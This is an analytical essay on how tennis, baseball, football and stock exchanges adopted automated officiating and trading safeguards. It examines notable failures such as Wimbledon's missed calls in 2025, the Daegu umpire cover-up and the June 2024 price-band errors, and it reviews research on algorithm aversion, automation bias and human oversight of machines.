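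That is a change from May, when a club official told Kim that the core problem with ABS was a lack of proper communication. Park Hae-min thinks players have largely adapted after three seasons. Consultation and some acceptance came after the Korean league decided to automate, so they cannot explain that decision, but they may help explain why ABS has lasted.

### Experiments on algorithm aversion

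Many people are reluctant to rely on an algorithm even when it outperforms them, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In 2018 the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answers slightly.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the second experiment with a different task in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They recruited people online to predict how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour, using details such as the weather and the time of day. More accurate predictions earned a bigger bonus. The 280 participants in the final sample knew that average demand was 190 bicycles and that a computer model's predictions were off by 80 on average.

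In one group, people chose between using the model's predictions unchanged and making their own, and 51% chose the model. In a second group, people who chose the model could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, and 74% chose it.

Explaining the model made much less difference. Among people who had seen charts of how it worked, 64% chose it, compared with 60% of those who had not, and a gap that small could be due to chance.

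Participants did better when they had some control over the model's predictions, but not as well as the model alone. The average error was 128 bicycles in the group that could not adjust the model, 110 in the group that could adjust it slightly, and 100 in a third group that saw every prediction and could change it freely. The model's stated average error was 80. Participants' changes usually made the predictions worse, but 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions.

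Baseball's challenge system gives players similarly limited control, which may be one reason they preferred it to full automation. The comparison is loose, because players can only decide when to ask for the machine's answer and cannot adjust it. The participants were also choosing a tool for their own use, whereas an athlete has to accept a decision about a tool that someone else uses.

This second difference may explain why errors have not driven athletes back to human officials. People in the experiments could stop using an algorithm they had lost faith in, but a player who loses faith in ABS can only complain, and the league decides whether to keep it. Korean players complain that the zone moves, and Kim reports that clubs' own analysts distrust the ABS readings. Yet the leading critics do not want umpires to call pitches again.

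### What people lose when enforcement is perfect

People can resist automation without being mistaken about its accuracy. Meg Leta Jones and Karen Levy, who study law and technology, examined disputes about automated officiating in American football, baseball, golf and tennis. In *Sporting Chances* (2018), they argue that imperfect human enforcement supports six values: drama, adversity, custom, integrity, humanity and dignity.

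Golfers call penalties on themselves. Jones told Popular Science, in *Before trying robot judges, let’s learn from robot referees*, that instant video review would "take away the honesty" of the golfer. If a camera catches every offence, a player has no opportunity to own up to one that nobody else saw. Even enforcement that never made a mistake would therefore remove something golfers value.

In the same article, the law professor Ryan Calo extended the argument to jaywalking. Jaywalking was illegal in both Seattle and New York, but New Yorkers were much less likely to get into trouble for it. A machine that enforced the written rule in New York would in effect impose a new one. MLB faced this problem with curveballs in its first automated zone.

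The values Jones and Levy describe help explain what people miss after officiating is automated, but they predict poorly which institutions will automate. Three of the four Grand Slam tennis tournaments have since removed their line judges, despite regrets about the lost drama. Korean baseball gave up pitch framing, while American baseball kept it.

Automation can also create drama. Lee and colleagues surveyed 32 adults who watch a league in which ABS calls every pitch, and asked what challenges would add. The viewers liked that framing would keep its value and that they could watch players judge when to contest a call. The researchers recruited these viewers from their personal networks, so the answers may not represent other fans. Many people in the wider public seem not to care much. In a Talker Research poll, 38% loved MLB's challenge system, 20% did not, and 42% did not know what to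 think.

In the challenge system's first season, umpires' ejections of players and managers over ball and strike calls fell by about 90%, according to 이 (2026), in *'ABS 챌린지 도입 잘했네, 거의 불만제로' MLB 관련 퇴장 90%나 감소*. Challenges corrected only about two calls per game, so many wrong calls presumably still stood. Having an official way to object may have reduced arguments more than the improvement in accuracy did. One fan told Wang and colleagues that both teams and the umpires could accept ABS as the final arbiter because it gave "a sense of objectivity".

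### Whether accuracy was the real reason

Institutions may have automated because machines were more accurate, or they may have had other reasons and cited accuracy afterwards. The order of events somewhat supports the first explanation. The ATP's head of rules was already defending live electronic calling on grounds of accuracy in 2017, well before the pandemic. Wimbledon announced its decision later, after what the ATP described as extensive testing at that summer's Championships.

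But accuracy does not explain the timing very well. The US Open had cameras on every court for two years before the pandemic gave it a reason to remove line judges. The ATP, which runs the men's tour, committed to electronic calling on clay, the most difficult surface for the technology, and acknowledged at the time that it had not finished testing there.

The ATP found that people in tennis cared most about accuracy and consistency. Most people would probably say that whatever the ATP planned to do, and their answer does not show how much weight the ATP gave to the data it hoped to sell.

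Institutions also reached different conclusions about electronic calling on clay. The WTA cited several seasons of testing when Charleston adopted it in 2025. Later that year, the French federation confirmed that it would keep its line judges, both because it doubted the technology and because it needed to recruit and train officials.

Wang and colleagues argue that in baseball, perceived accuracy mattered more than technical accuracy, citing the league's adjustments to the strike zone and fans' trust in the animation. They interviewed seven MLB executives and 11 fans but no current players or umpires, so the study is better evidence about the league's design choices than about why players accepted them.

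Accuracy was probably a requirement in sport, since none of these bodies adopted a machine it thought was worse than its officials. Accuracy made automation possible and easy to defend, but the pandemic and the wish for the same conditions at every tournament better explain when tennis adopted it. Income from data may have added to the case in tennis.

Internal documents could reveal more about why institutions accepted automated decisions. Accuracy was a real test if a governing body set a maximum error rate in advance and was ready to reject a system that exceeded it. It probably mattered less if the body signed a supply contract before the trials ended. Budgets would show how much the institution expected to save, how much it expected to earn from data, and whether it would have gone ahead at a loss. Board minutes would show whether it considered other ways to reduce errors, such as adding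 challenges on more courts. Wimbledon could publish its 2024 test results beside the line judges' calls on the same balls, and the ATP could release the questions and answers from its research.

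## How institutions handled errors after automating

When a machine makes a mistake, the governing body that adopted it for its accuracy has to decide what happens to the affected point, goal or trade, and whether to change the system or the rules afterwards.

### Five kinds of failure

The failures fall into five kinds:

- Wrong measurement: the machine puts the ball or the player in the wrong place.
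- Silent failure: the machine gives no call and no warning.
- False alarm: the machine makes a call that nothing in play justified.
- Operator mistake: someone running the machine sets it up wrongly or turns it off.
- Bad input data: the machine works properly but applies its rule to wrong numbers.

An incident can be both an operator's mistake and a silent failure, because the first is a cause and the second is a symptom. At Wimbledon in 2025, for example, an operator's mistake led to a silent failure.

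Players often say the system measured wrongly but can seldom prove it. Punto de Break's *Arbitraje electrónico* reports that at Madrid in April 2026, after the system had treated a ball as good, Elena Rybakina pointed to a mark that looked out. Earlier disputes there showed that marks on clay can mislead. On grass, people sometimes look for a puff of chalk dust from the line, which the ITF also considers unreliable.

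At Wimbledon in 2025, Emma Raducanu said it was disappointing "that the calls can be so wrong", and Jack Draper also complained. Belinda Bencic, who usually liked the technology, thought it was inaccurate at this tournament. The All England Club replied that it had full confidence in the tracking. The calls stood because only high-speed film of the disputed bounces could have shown who was right.

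### Wimbledon's missing calls

On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia played Sonay Kartal of Britain in the fourth round on Centre Court. Pavlyuchenkova was serving at 4–4 in the first set, one point from winning the game, when Kartal hit a backhand well beyond the baseline and the system did not call it out.

Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing, and the chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted the match. According to the BBC's *'Human error'*, he told the crowd he would check whether the system was running, "because there was no audio call". After a phone call, he announced that the system had failed to track the point and ordered a replay. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game.

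"They stole the game from me," Pavlyuchenkova told Helwerth. She suggested afterwards that he might have been afraid to make such a big decision against a British player. She saved a set point and won 7–6, 6–4, reaching the quarter-finals despite the failure.

The club's explanation changed over the following day. The club first said that an operator's error had deactivated the system "on the point in question". Later on Sunday, it said that the operators had turned off tracking on part of the server's side of the court for a whole game. The system missed three calls during that game. Helwerth, who did not know that tracking was off, had called the first two balls out himself.

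On Monday the club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, added that operators normally shut the system down between matches and that someone had done so by accident during this one. She would not say who made the mistake or exactly how. KSL's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech* (2025) reports that Bolton also faulted Helwerth, and the review official and the Hawk-Eye official for not warning him.

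The club apologised to both players. Hours after Bolton spoke, it announced that Hawk-Eye's operators could no longer turn off ball tracking by hand, and that "this error cannot now be repeated". The full statements appear in Sky Sports' *Wimbledon officials apologise to players after line-calling technology turned off in malfunction* (2025).

The later explanation was more worrying than the first. A system might lose track of one ball for many reasons, but here part of the court had no tracking for a whole game and nobody in the booth told the umpire. Helwerth's calls were a clue, because the system had made no call on two balls that he saw land out. His calls corrected those two points, but play continued with part of the court still untracked.

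Controls are badly designed if one accidental action can disable the system on part of a court without alerting the umpire. Bolton said the technology had worked "optimally" and that the mistake was human, but this is a narrow view, and the club's own remedy was to change the controls.

### What the umpire should have done

The rulebook that the BBC quotes covers this situation. If the system makes no call, "the call shall be made by the chair umpire". If the umpire is "unable to determine if the ball was in or out", the players replay the point. The rule applies only when a shot ends the point or a player stops play, as Pavlyuchenkova did.

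Whether Helwerth applied the rule correctly therefore depends on what he saw. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her after the match that he had also seen the ball out. If he was sure at the time, he should have called the ball out and given her the game. Bolton assumed he "had not seen it properly". If so, a replay was correct. Both accounts could be true if he became sure only later, perhaps after seeing a recording.

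The former Wimbledon champion Pat Cash found it "mind-boggling" that Helwerth had not called such an obvious ball. Kartal said she did not know whether the ball was in or out, and thought a replay was the fairest solution.

### The changes for 2026

Pavlyuchenkova had asked for video checks like those in football. In 2026 the club introduced video review on six show courts for the chair umpire's judgement calls, such as whether a ball had bounced twice or whether a player had touched the net or hindered an opponent. Players could request as many reviews as they liked, but Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026) reported that they still could not challenge electronic line calls.

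The scoreboards on every court also began to display "out" and "fault", because spectators had struggled to hear the automated calls, according to Sky Sports' *Wimbledon*. These signals help when people don't hear a call, but not when the system fails to make one, because the scoreboard then looks the same as it does after a good ball. The red lights that Dickson describes at the US Open have the same limitation.

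### A false "fault" two days later

On 8 July 2025, Taylor Fritz was playing Karen Khachanov in a Wimbledon quarter-final when an automated voice called "fault" in the middle of a rally. Fritz's shot had landed in. The umpire ordered the point replayed, and Fritz went on to win the match in four sets.

According to the club's statement in RNZ, Fritz had begun his service motion while a ball boy or girl was still crossing the court by the net. The system did not detect that the point had started, so it treated one of his later shots as a serve. A serve must land in the service box, but a rally shot may land anywhere in the opponent's court, so the system may have measured the bounce accurately and still applied the wrong rule.

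This failure was much easier to notice than the one on Centre Court because everyone heard a call that made no sense, but it still disrupted the point. Khachanov told reporters it was "scary to let machines do what they want".

### When officials treat silence as an answer

Football's goal-line technology also failed silently on 17 June 2020, in a Premier League match between Aston Villa and Sheffield United. Just before half-time, Villa's goalkeeper, Orjan Nyland, caught a free kick, collided with a team-mate and fell over his own goal line with the ball in his hands. The referee, Michael Oliver, pointed to his watch to show that it had not signalled a goal. He did not award one, and the match finished 0–0.

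Hawk-Eye admitted that the ball had crossed the line and apologised "unreservedly", according to NBC Sports. It said that all seven cameras around the goal were "significantly occluded by the goalkeeper, defender and goalpost", that occlusion this severe had never occurred in more than 9,000 matches, and that the system had been functional throughout (Sports Illustrated, 2020).

The failure was clearly rare, but measuring failures per match may make the system look more reliable than it is, because in many matches no ball comes close enough to the goal line to test it. A better measure would be failures per close incident, like the error rate for close line calls in tennis.

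Football also had a fallback that could have corrected the mistake, because the VAR was allowed to check whether a goal had been scored. The referees' organisation, PGMOL, said in a statement quoted by Trusted Reviews that the VAR did not intervene because the officials on the pitch had received no signal and the situation was unique. But the VAR needed to check whether the lack of a signal was correct. The officials trusted the goal-line system so much that they took the lack of a signal as evidence that there was no goal.

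The match remained a draw. In a discussion of possible legal claims over sports technology, the lawyers Powell, Vale and Barnard noted that the two lost points made little difference to Sheffield United by the end of the season. The draw mattered more to Aston Villa, who avoided relegation by one point.

### The missed call in Cincinnati

In Cincinnati in August 2024, the system missed an out call during a rally between Fritz and Brandon Nakashima. It interrupted play late with "stop, stop", and the screens then showed that an earlier shot by Nakashima had landed well out. The chair umpire, Greg Allensworth, ordered a replay instead of giving Fritz the point, because Fritz had not stopped playing in time.

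Fritz said the ball had been about a foot out and asked why a player should have to stop when the tournament had electronic line calling. Frances Tiafoe had lost a point in a similar way in Montreal the week before. Open Court reported that the system missed a long return by Alejandro Tabilo when Tiafoe was serving at 4–5, 30–30.

The ATP changed its procedure two days after Fritz's match. If the review official finds during a rally that an earlier ball was out, "that decision will stand", according to the tour's statement in *ATP issues "common sense" rule change after electronic line-calling controversy in Cincinnati*. Fritz, who had lost the match, sarcastically called it "Groundbreaking stuff" that "If you hit a ball out then you lose the point".

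This was a good remedy for the failure in Cincinnati, where the system had data showing that the ball was out but did not call it in time. It would not have helped Pavlyuchenkova, because the ITF (2025) accepts a late "out" call only if the review official confirms that the system was working correctly, and there was no tracking data for her point.

### Wrong price bands on American exchanges

On 3 June 2024, software on American stock exchanges halted trading in dozens of shares because it had received the wrong price bands, the limits that trigger pauses in single stocks. The Consolidated Tape Association (CTA), the industry body that publishes the bands, published incorrect ones between 9:30 and 10:27 that morning.

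The CTA said the problem "may have been related to a new software release" (The Stack, 2024). The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) initially reported halts in up to 40 securities. According to a later update, the wrong bands might have affected 49 securities (FTF News, 2024).

In Global Trading's *Falling like dominoes* (2024), Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading said the false bands had helped to cause the kind of extreme price that bands are meant to prevent. They were so far from the real prices, he said, that brokers cancelled their orders when the bands arrived. With few orders left, shares could trade at absurd prices until a halt took effect. Class A shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, fell from about $622,000 to about $185 within seconds.

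The CTA recovered by switching to a back-up data centre that still ran the old software. After the switch, another exchange, IEX, had a fault and stopped updating some of the quotes it sent to the CTA. The previous Thursday, a separate fault had interrupted live data for the S&P 500 and the Dow for more than an hour, according to Randewich and Basil. The market-wide circuit breaker depends on the S&P 500 data.

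### Cheap trades cancelled, expensive trades kept

The NYSE and other exchanges cancelled the Berkshire trades made between 9:50 and 9:51 at or below $603,718.30. Fortune (2024) calculated that $925 spent at the lowest price would otherwise have bought shares worth more than $3 million.

The cut-off was exactly 3% below $622,390, which was close to the normal price. Exchange rules generally used the same 3% limit to identify erroneous trades in shares above $50. After the 2010 flash crash, by contrast, exchanges cancelled trades using a threshold that no published rule had set in advance.

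Other investors lost money when trading resumed. During the nearly two-hour halt, many small investors ordered Berkshire shares at whatever price was available, apparently hoping to pay $185. The shares reopened at $648,000, reached $741,971 less than two minutes later, and closed at $631,110. Someone who bought one share at the peak was down almost $111,000 by the close.

Brokers asked the exchanges to cancel these expensive trades too. The exchanges replied that they had no authority to review the trades because they were within the published price bands. In *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024*, Galik (2024) puts total losses to traders, brokers and the exchange group in the tens of millions of dollars. After protests, the NYSE and its affiliate compensated some firms under an exchange rule.

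Milan Galik runs Interactive Brokers, whose customers were among the buyers, so the company had an interest in getting the trades cancelled. But the gap in the rules that the letter describes is real. The bands follow recent prices, so during a rapid rise they can move up with the price they are supposed to limit. Once trading had resumed, nobody could cancel a trade merely because its price was absurd.

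Galik asked regulators to once again let exchanges cancel such trades in extraordinary circumstances, perhaps only when a majority of exchanges agreed. But this would make traders less sure that a completed trade would stand. Galik also suggested that the NYSE had reopened too soon. The last published price was still $185 because the exchange did not cancel the false trades until nearly 4 p.m. If it had cancelled them before reopening, which would have required no new power, many investors might have withdrawn their orders.

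### Comparing the remedies

| Failure | Kind | Immediate result | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield United's goal, 2020 | Silent failure | No goal; the draw stood | Apology |
| Fritz v Nakashima, 2024 | Silent failure | Replay | New ATP procedure |
| Price bands, June 2024 | Bad input data | Trading halts | Old software restored; some trades cancelled; some firms compensated |
| Pavlyuchenkova v Kartal, 2025 | Operator mistake and silent failure | Replay | Apology; operators lost the power to turn tracking off |
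| Fritz v Khachanov, 2025 | False alarm | Replay | Public explanation |

A replay is a sensible response when a false alarm stops a rally, because nobody knows who would have won the point. Officials at the 2020 US Open refused to replay a point after a similar false call, but the players had carried on. A replay is a poor response when the ball was plainly out, because the point should already be over and the player who hit it out gets another chance.

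The correct call would have won Pavlyuchenkova the game. Replaying the point instead gave her about an 88% chance of winning it, assuming she won 60% of the points on her serve. Losing the replayed point would have taken the game to deuce, where a player has to move two points ahead to win. Her chance from deuce would have been 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%, so her chance at the start of the replay was 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.69, or 88%.

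Cancelling a mistaken result works better on a financial exchange than in sport, because an exchange can reverse a trade and return the money. Removing one point from a finished tennis match would also change the score at which the players contested every later point.

Compensation is also unlikely in tennis. Under the *2026 Official Grand Slam Rule Book* (Grand Slam Tennis, 2026), players who enter a Grand Slam tournament waive all claims against its organisers. Redesigning the system or the rules protects future competitors but doesn't help a player who has already lost a point to an error.

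### Did Wimbledon remove a safeguard?

If line judges had been on court, the camera failure in Pavlyuchenkova's match would probably have done no harm. The judge watching the baseline would have called Kartal's shot out. If a player had challenged that call, the missing tracking data would have exposed the fault, and the call would have stood.

The switch to electronic line calling removed these protections and left much of the job of noticing failures to the players, who are badly placed to do it. A player who benefits from a missed call has no reason to stop, and one who stops for a ball that was in loses the point. After the Cincinnati match, Ben Shelton objected, "It shouldn't be on the player to stop the point."

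Bolton rejected the idea of going back. According to KSL, Bolton said the match had needed a working system rather than line judges.

A good argument for this position is that bringing back line judges would have added many ordinary mistakes to prevent a rare failure. When players could challenge line judges, they got about 1% of points corrected, or one or two in a match of 140 points. Other wrong calls may have gone unchallenged.

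But Bolton's answer assumes that the organisers can keep the system active. Taking away the operators' off switch doesn't prevent other interruptions, such as the power cut that disrupted line calling on the main court at the Miami Open. A line judge who loses sight of a ball may miss one call, whereas a system without tracking will miss every "out" call on that part of the court until someone notices.

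No institution in these cases appears to have brought back the officials it replaced. Wimbledon kept electronic line calling for 2026, and the ATP made it compulsory across its main tour within months of the failures in Montreal and Cincinnati. Korean baseball kept its automated strike zone after umpires concealed a missed call. Football and the exchanges had fewer officials to bring back, since referees had stayed on the pitch and the trading halts had been automatic from the start.

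Wimbledon could make a silent failure visible without bringing back line judges. The system could show the chair umpire a light while it is tracking the ball. If the light were off, the umpire would know that the system had failed and that the absence of a call did not mean the ball was in. The club's announced changes do not include a warning of this kind. Under the 2026 Grand Slam rule book, the review official is responsible for monitoring the system and telling the chair umpire immediately if it fails, a warning that Helwerth did not get.

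## What a human who stays in the process adds

During the Pavlyuchenkova match at Wimbledon, Nico Helwerth called two balls out while part of the court had no tracking. People who want to keep a human in an automated process hope for this kind of intervention, with someone catching the machine's errors and taking responsibility for the result. But the officials in the booth never warned him that the tracking was off. Critics of human checking expect such lapses, arguing that a person who seldom has reason to disagree with a machine becomes a formality or adds mistakes the machine would not have made.

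One side is often thinking of a human who makes a first call that a machine may correct, and the other of a human who checks and relays a call that a machine has made.

### How review changed line judges' calls

Tennis has unusually good evidence on the first of these jobs because Hawk-Eye was tracking balls at some tournaments before players could challenge calls there. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, used these records to compare officials' first calls with and without review. Their sample has 698 men's singles matches from 2005 to 2008, none on clay, including 109 in which players could not challenge.

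The tracking records do not include the officials' calls, so the economists inferred them from who won each point. If a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, the officials had wrongly treated it as in. If every ball in a rally landed in but the last player to hit the ball lost the point, the officials had wrongly called that shot out. The economists also used records of challenges to recover calls that Hawk-Eye had reversed, and checked their method against video of 43 matches.

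Before review was introduced, officials called about 25% of balls "in" when they had landed up to 20 mm out. With review, this error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher, while the rate of mistaken "out" calls on balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line was 4.1 points lower. The share of all balls within 20 mm of the line that officials called "in" rose from 43% to 49%, partly offsetting their earlier tendency to call good balls out.

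Officials showed no sign of taking less care because the machine would catch their mistakes. For balls within 100 mm of the line, their overall error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They seem to have made fewer mistakes on rally shots, but their error rate on serves within 20 mm of the line rose by 7.3 percentage points.

### Why a wrong "out" call is harder to undo

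Suppose a forehand lands 10 mm out and the line judge doesn't call it out. The opponent stops and challenges, Hawk-Eye shows the ball was out, and the opponent wins the point.

Now suppose the forehand lands 10 mm in and the line judge calls it out, stopping play. Even if the player who hit the ball challenges successfully, the rally cannot resume. The chair umpire must decide whether the opponent could have returned the ball, and then award the point or order a replay. Either decision may start another argument, which an official can avoid by not calling a doubtful ball out.

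Officials' behaviour within matches fits this explanation. They were more likely to call later close balls in after Hawk-Eye had reversed a wrong "out" call, and less likely to after it had reversed a wrong "in" call. The first response was stronger, by 8.9 percentage points for each additional reversal. A leading official from the time told the economists that nobody had instructed umpires to make more "in" calls. Officials may have wanted to avoid repeating a public mistake, or they may have learned from the corrections.

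### What the change in errors did to the value of review

A tournament deciding whether to buy a challenge system might assume that its line judges will go on calling as before. Almog and colleagues show why this could give the wrong answer. Their figures for every 100 balls that landed within 100 mm of the line are:

| | Mistaken "in" calls | Mistaken "out" calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First calls without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
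| First calls with review | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Corrected after a challenge | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Still wrong after review | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Nearly three-quarters of the officials' mistakes on these balls were never corrected by a challenge, according to the estimate in the last row. Challenge records alone could not provide this estimate.

If the line judges had not changed their behaviour, and players had corrected the same share of each kind of mistake, 10.2 mistakes per 100 close calls would have remained after review instead of 9.0. Review removed 4.9 mistakes rather than the 3.7 the tournament would have expected. If all mistakes do equal harm and corrections have no drawbacks, the system was about 32% more valuable than this simple forecast implied.

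The result can go the other way when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If a mistaken "in" call does ten units of harm and a mistaken "out" call does one, the forecast benefit of review would be 20.7 units per 100 calls, but the actual benefit would be 18.4, because officials now make more mistaken "in" calls. The forecast overstates the benefit once a mistaken "in" call does roughly four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call. In tennis, a player usually loses about one point from either mistake, so the change probably helped. In medicine, missing a disease and raising a false alarm can do very different amounts of harm.

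These calculations compare tournaments with and without review, which was not randomly assigned. Nearly all the tournaments without review came earlier, and the data do not identify individual officials, so the economists could not follow the same people from one system to the other. Taken alone, the 4.1-point fall in mistaken "out" calls could easily be chance (p = 0.256). The evidence is stronger for the two changes together, since mistakes just outside the line rose by 14.5 points relative to mistakes up to 40 mm inside it (p = 0.034). But when the economists compared only events observed under both systems, the gap shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. Officials probably started favouring "in", but the size of the shift is uncertain.

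### American umpires in the first season of challenges

Major League Baseball's umpires also changed their calls when players gained the right to challenge them. Lee and colleagues compared more than four million pitches from 2015 to 2026. In 2026, the zone that umpires called moved closer to the ABS zone than the earlier trend predicted, but their ability to tell a pitch just inside the edge from one just outside it followed its earlier trend.

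As in tennis, this changed the mix of errors. Between 2015 and 2025, umpires called strikes on 42% of four-seam fastballs just outside the zone. In 2026 that fell to 25%. The share of four-seam fastballs just inside the zone that they wrongly called balls stayed at about 15%. For changeups, a slower pitch, the share wrongly called balls rose from 13% to 18%, so some pitchers lost strikes they had earned.

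Individual corrections had a short-lived effect. After ABS changed a ball to a strike, umpires called a slightly larger zone along the same edge for the rest of the game. Lee and colleagues could no longer detect the adjustment by the start of the umpires' next game.

Some old biases also weakened. Umpires had called a smaller zone for several-time All-Stars than for other batters, and this gap narrowed in 2026. But they still called the largest zone when the batter had three balls and no strikes, and the smallest when he had two strikes and no balls.

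Another 2026 paper, *Avoiding Being Caught* by Constantine Michopoulos and four co-authors, examined how the threat of a challenge affects umpires during a game. According to Almog and colleagues, it shows that umpires can shift their threshold for calling a strike when the pressure from challenges is uneven. This could happen, for example, if one team has used up its challenges and the other has not.

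The season-long changes may have other causes. MLB introduced challenges and a new definition of the strike zone at the same time for all its umpires. Umpires also get private coaching during games. Deseret News (2026) quotes the ESPN reporter Jeff Passan saying that they can talk to the ABS operator, who may tell them they are calling strikes "a little bit off the plate". An umpire who follows this advice may be responding to the operator rather than to the fear of a public reversal.

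### What umpires lose when a machine makes the calls

Under full automation, the umpire is also the fallback. If the system fails, someone who has spent months repeating calls from an earpiece may have to judge pitches again. Cho (2024), in *Essays on Human Capital*, measured how well umpires do this. The study covers more than 62,000 professional games from 2017 to 2023, including trials of full automation in two American minor leagues. Some umpires in these trials later moved to leagues without ABS.

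While the machine supplied the calls, the umpires' accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher. When they went back to judging pitches themselves, their accuracy was 2.0 points lower than before they first used the system, or three more mistakes in a game of 150 pitches. The decline was 3.6 points in the first game back, 1.7 about halfway through the season, and still about one point near the end.

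Lack of practice does not seem to explain all of this. The minor leagues cancelled their 2020 season because of the pandemic, while the major leagues played a short one. In their first month back, minor-league umpires had lost only 0.8 points relative to major-league umpires. A season of repeating a machine's calls may therefore weaken umpires' skills more than a season off, perhaps because they have less reason to keep practising a skill they expect a machine to replace.

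The most accurate umpires lost the most, 4.7 points, while the least accurate lost an insignificant 0.9. Automation may not have caused all of that difference, because Cho ranked umpires by their accuracy in the year before it was introduced, and some at the top had probably had an unusually good year that they would not have repeated.

Umpires may also have learned a different strike zone. From July 2021, the automated zone in the trials was wider and shorter than the ordinary one. After umpires returned to ordinary games, their extra mistakes were mainly strikes called on pitches outside the zone, as one would expect if they were still applying the wider zone. But this would not explain why they also got worse at judging whether runners had reached first base safely. When they worked at first base, requests for video review rose by 0.1 per game, or 44%, and overturned calls accounted for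 the whole increase.

The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but institutions should not assume that officials will keep their skills while a machine does the work. Wimbledon's match assistants, who are part of its fallback, have the same problem. Frequent practice may help. In 2023 the top minor leagues used full automation for only part of each week, and after a single automated game accuracy dropped by just 0.3 points.

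### The missed strike in Daegu

In Korea, one umpire failed to pass on the machine's call, and his colleagues helped hide the failure. On 14 April 2024, the NC Dinos were playing the Samsung Lions in Daegu. In the third inning, the Dinos' pitcher, Lee Jae-hak, threw a pitch that ABS called a strike, but the plate umpire, Moon Seong-hoon, announced a ball.

Staff in the ABS control room had also heard "strike", according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Highest Level of Disciplinary Action in History*. The Dinos had a tablet in the dugout that showed the machine's calls after a delay. By the time they protested, Lee had thrown three more pitches.

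A live television microphone picked up the four umpires discussing the protest, so viewers at home could hear them, though people in the stadium could not. Daum's *KBO umps caught on mic conspiring to cover up missed call* (2024) reported that one told another that he had clearly heard a "ball", then added, "This is the only way out for us". The crew chief, Lee Min-ho, tried to blame the machine. The call stood because a team had to object before the next pitch, according to Daum's *Robot ump, human error and a hot mic*, and Samsung won 12–5.

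The next day the league suspended Lee Min-ho, Moon and a third umpire, Chu Pyung-ho, from regular-season games (The Korea Times, 2024). Within a week it dismissed a veteran umpire over the incident, and it then gave the clubs their earpieces.

The machine had worked, and several people knew its call. But the control-room staff did not correct Moon, and the Dinos found out too late to object. The umpires on the field could make up a story about the call because the teams had not heard it, and the microphone exposed them only by luck.

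The earpieces let both teams hear the call when the umpire does, so they can object in time. If the umpire mishears, the team that loses out has a reason to say so immediately. Lying about the machine's call would be useless, because both teams would know. This is a better safeguard than relying on the umpire's honesty or on punishment after the game. The earpieces would not reveal a pitch that ABS had measured wrongly, though, because everyone would hear the same wrong call.

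The incident also complicates the argument that a human takes responsibility for the machine. The league could punish the people involved, but they had used the machine as an excuse, and punishing them did not give the Dinos their strike.

### People who check machines

Automation bias is psychologists' term for excessive trust in a machine's output. It includes missing a problem because the machine gave no warning, as the VAR did when goal-line technology failed at Aston Villa in 2020. In a flight-simulation experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with an automated warning aid were more likely than people without one to miss events the aid failed to report.

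Explaining the machine's answer does not necessarily help. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether or not they were correct. Lee and colleagues also cite a study in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced this overreliance with interfaces that made people think more deliberately about the decision.

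Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, argued in 2022 that governments had ignored such evidence. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect of them. Requiring a human check can then make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, while the checker takes the blame for its mistakes. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

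Wimbledon's response in 2025 illustrates Green's point about blame, since the club partly blamed Helwerth. But Green's evidence does not show that removing the umpire would have been better. Without Helwerth, the first two missed calls might have stood as well.

Whether a person improves on a machine depends partly on which is better at the task. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 earlier experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. The AI systems in those experiments are now several years old, so the average is weak evidence about present systems. The pattern still fits the officiating cases, in which a person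 can seldom improve on a good measurement but may know things that the machine did not measure.

Newer studies show that combining a person's information with a machine's is difficult. Almog and colleagues cite an experiment with radiologists, reported in a paper revised in August 2026, as evidence that giving experts an AI system's predictions does not necessarily improve their average performance. A 2026 study by Maya Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people may not adjust enough when their private information becomes more or less valuable. They may therefore follow the machine too closely when they have important information that it lacks.

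People may also follow a recommendation because it protects them. In another 2026 study, Alex Albright found that recommendations to be lenient affected judges' bail decisions even when the information about risk stayed the same. One explanation is that judges who follow a system's recommendation to release someone get less of the blame if the decision turns out badly. If so, their approval is partly a way to share the blame, even though it looks like an independent check.

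### When a human adds information and when only a signature

A remaining human adds information when they have relevant evidence that the machine lacks, and enough time and authority to use it. Without these, their approval is only a signature. The same official can be in either position, depending on the call:

| Official | Adds information | Adds only a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Chair umpire with electronic line calling | The system makes no call on a ball that was plainly out | The system calls a ball out by 2 mm |
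| Umpire on clay | The mark is complete and clearly separate from the line | The mark is blurred, or may come from another shot |
| VAR checking offside | The software measured from an arm, or missed a touch | The software shows an attacker 3 cm onside |
| Assistant referee who hears an offside alert | The player may not have interfered with play | The player was 12 cm offside |
| Korean plate umpire | The system has plainly failed | Any ordinary pitch |

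A person who only signs off on the machine's calls can still have some value. Players may want someone on the field to speak to, and the plate umpire has other work to do. But an institution should not count that sign-off as protection against the machine's errors. In Korea, the person relaying the machine's call introduced an error that an automated voice announcing the strike could have avoided.

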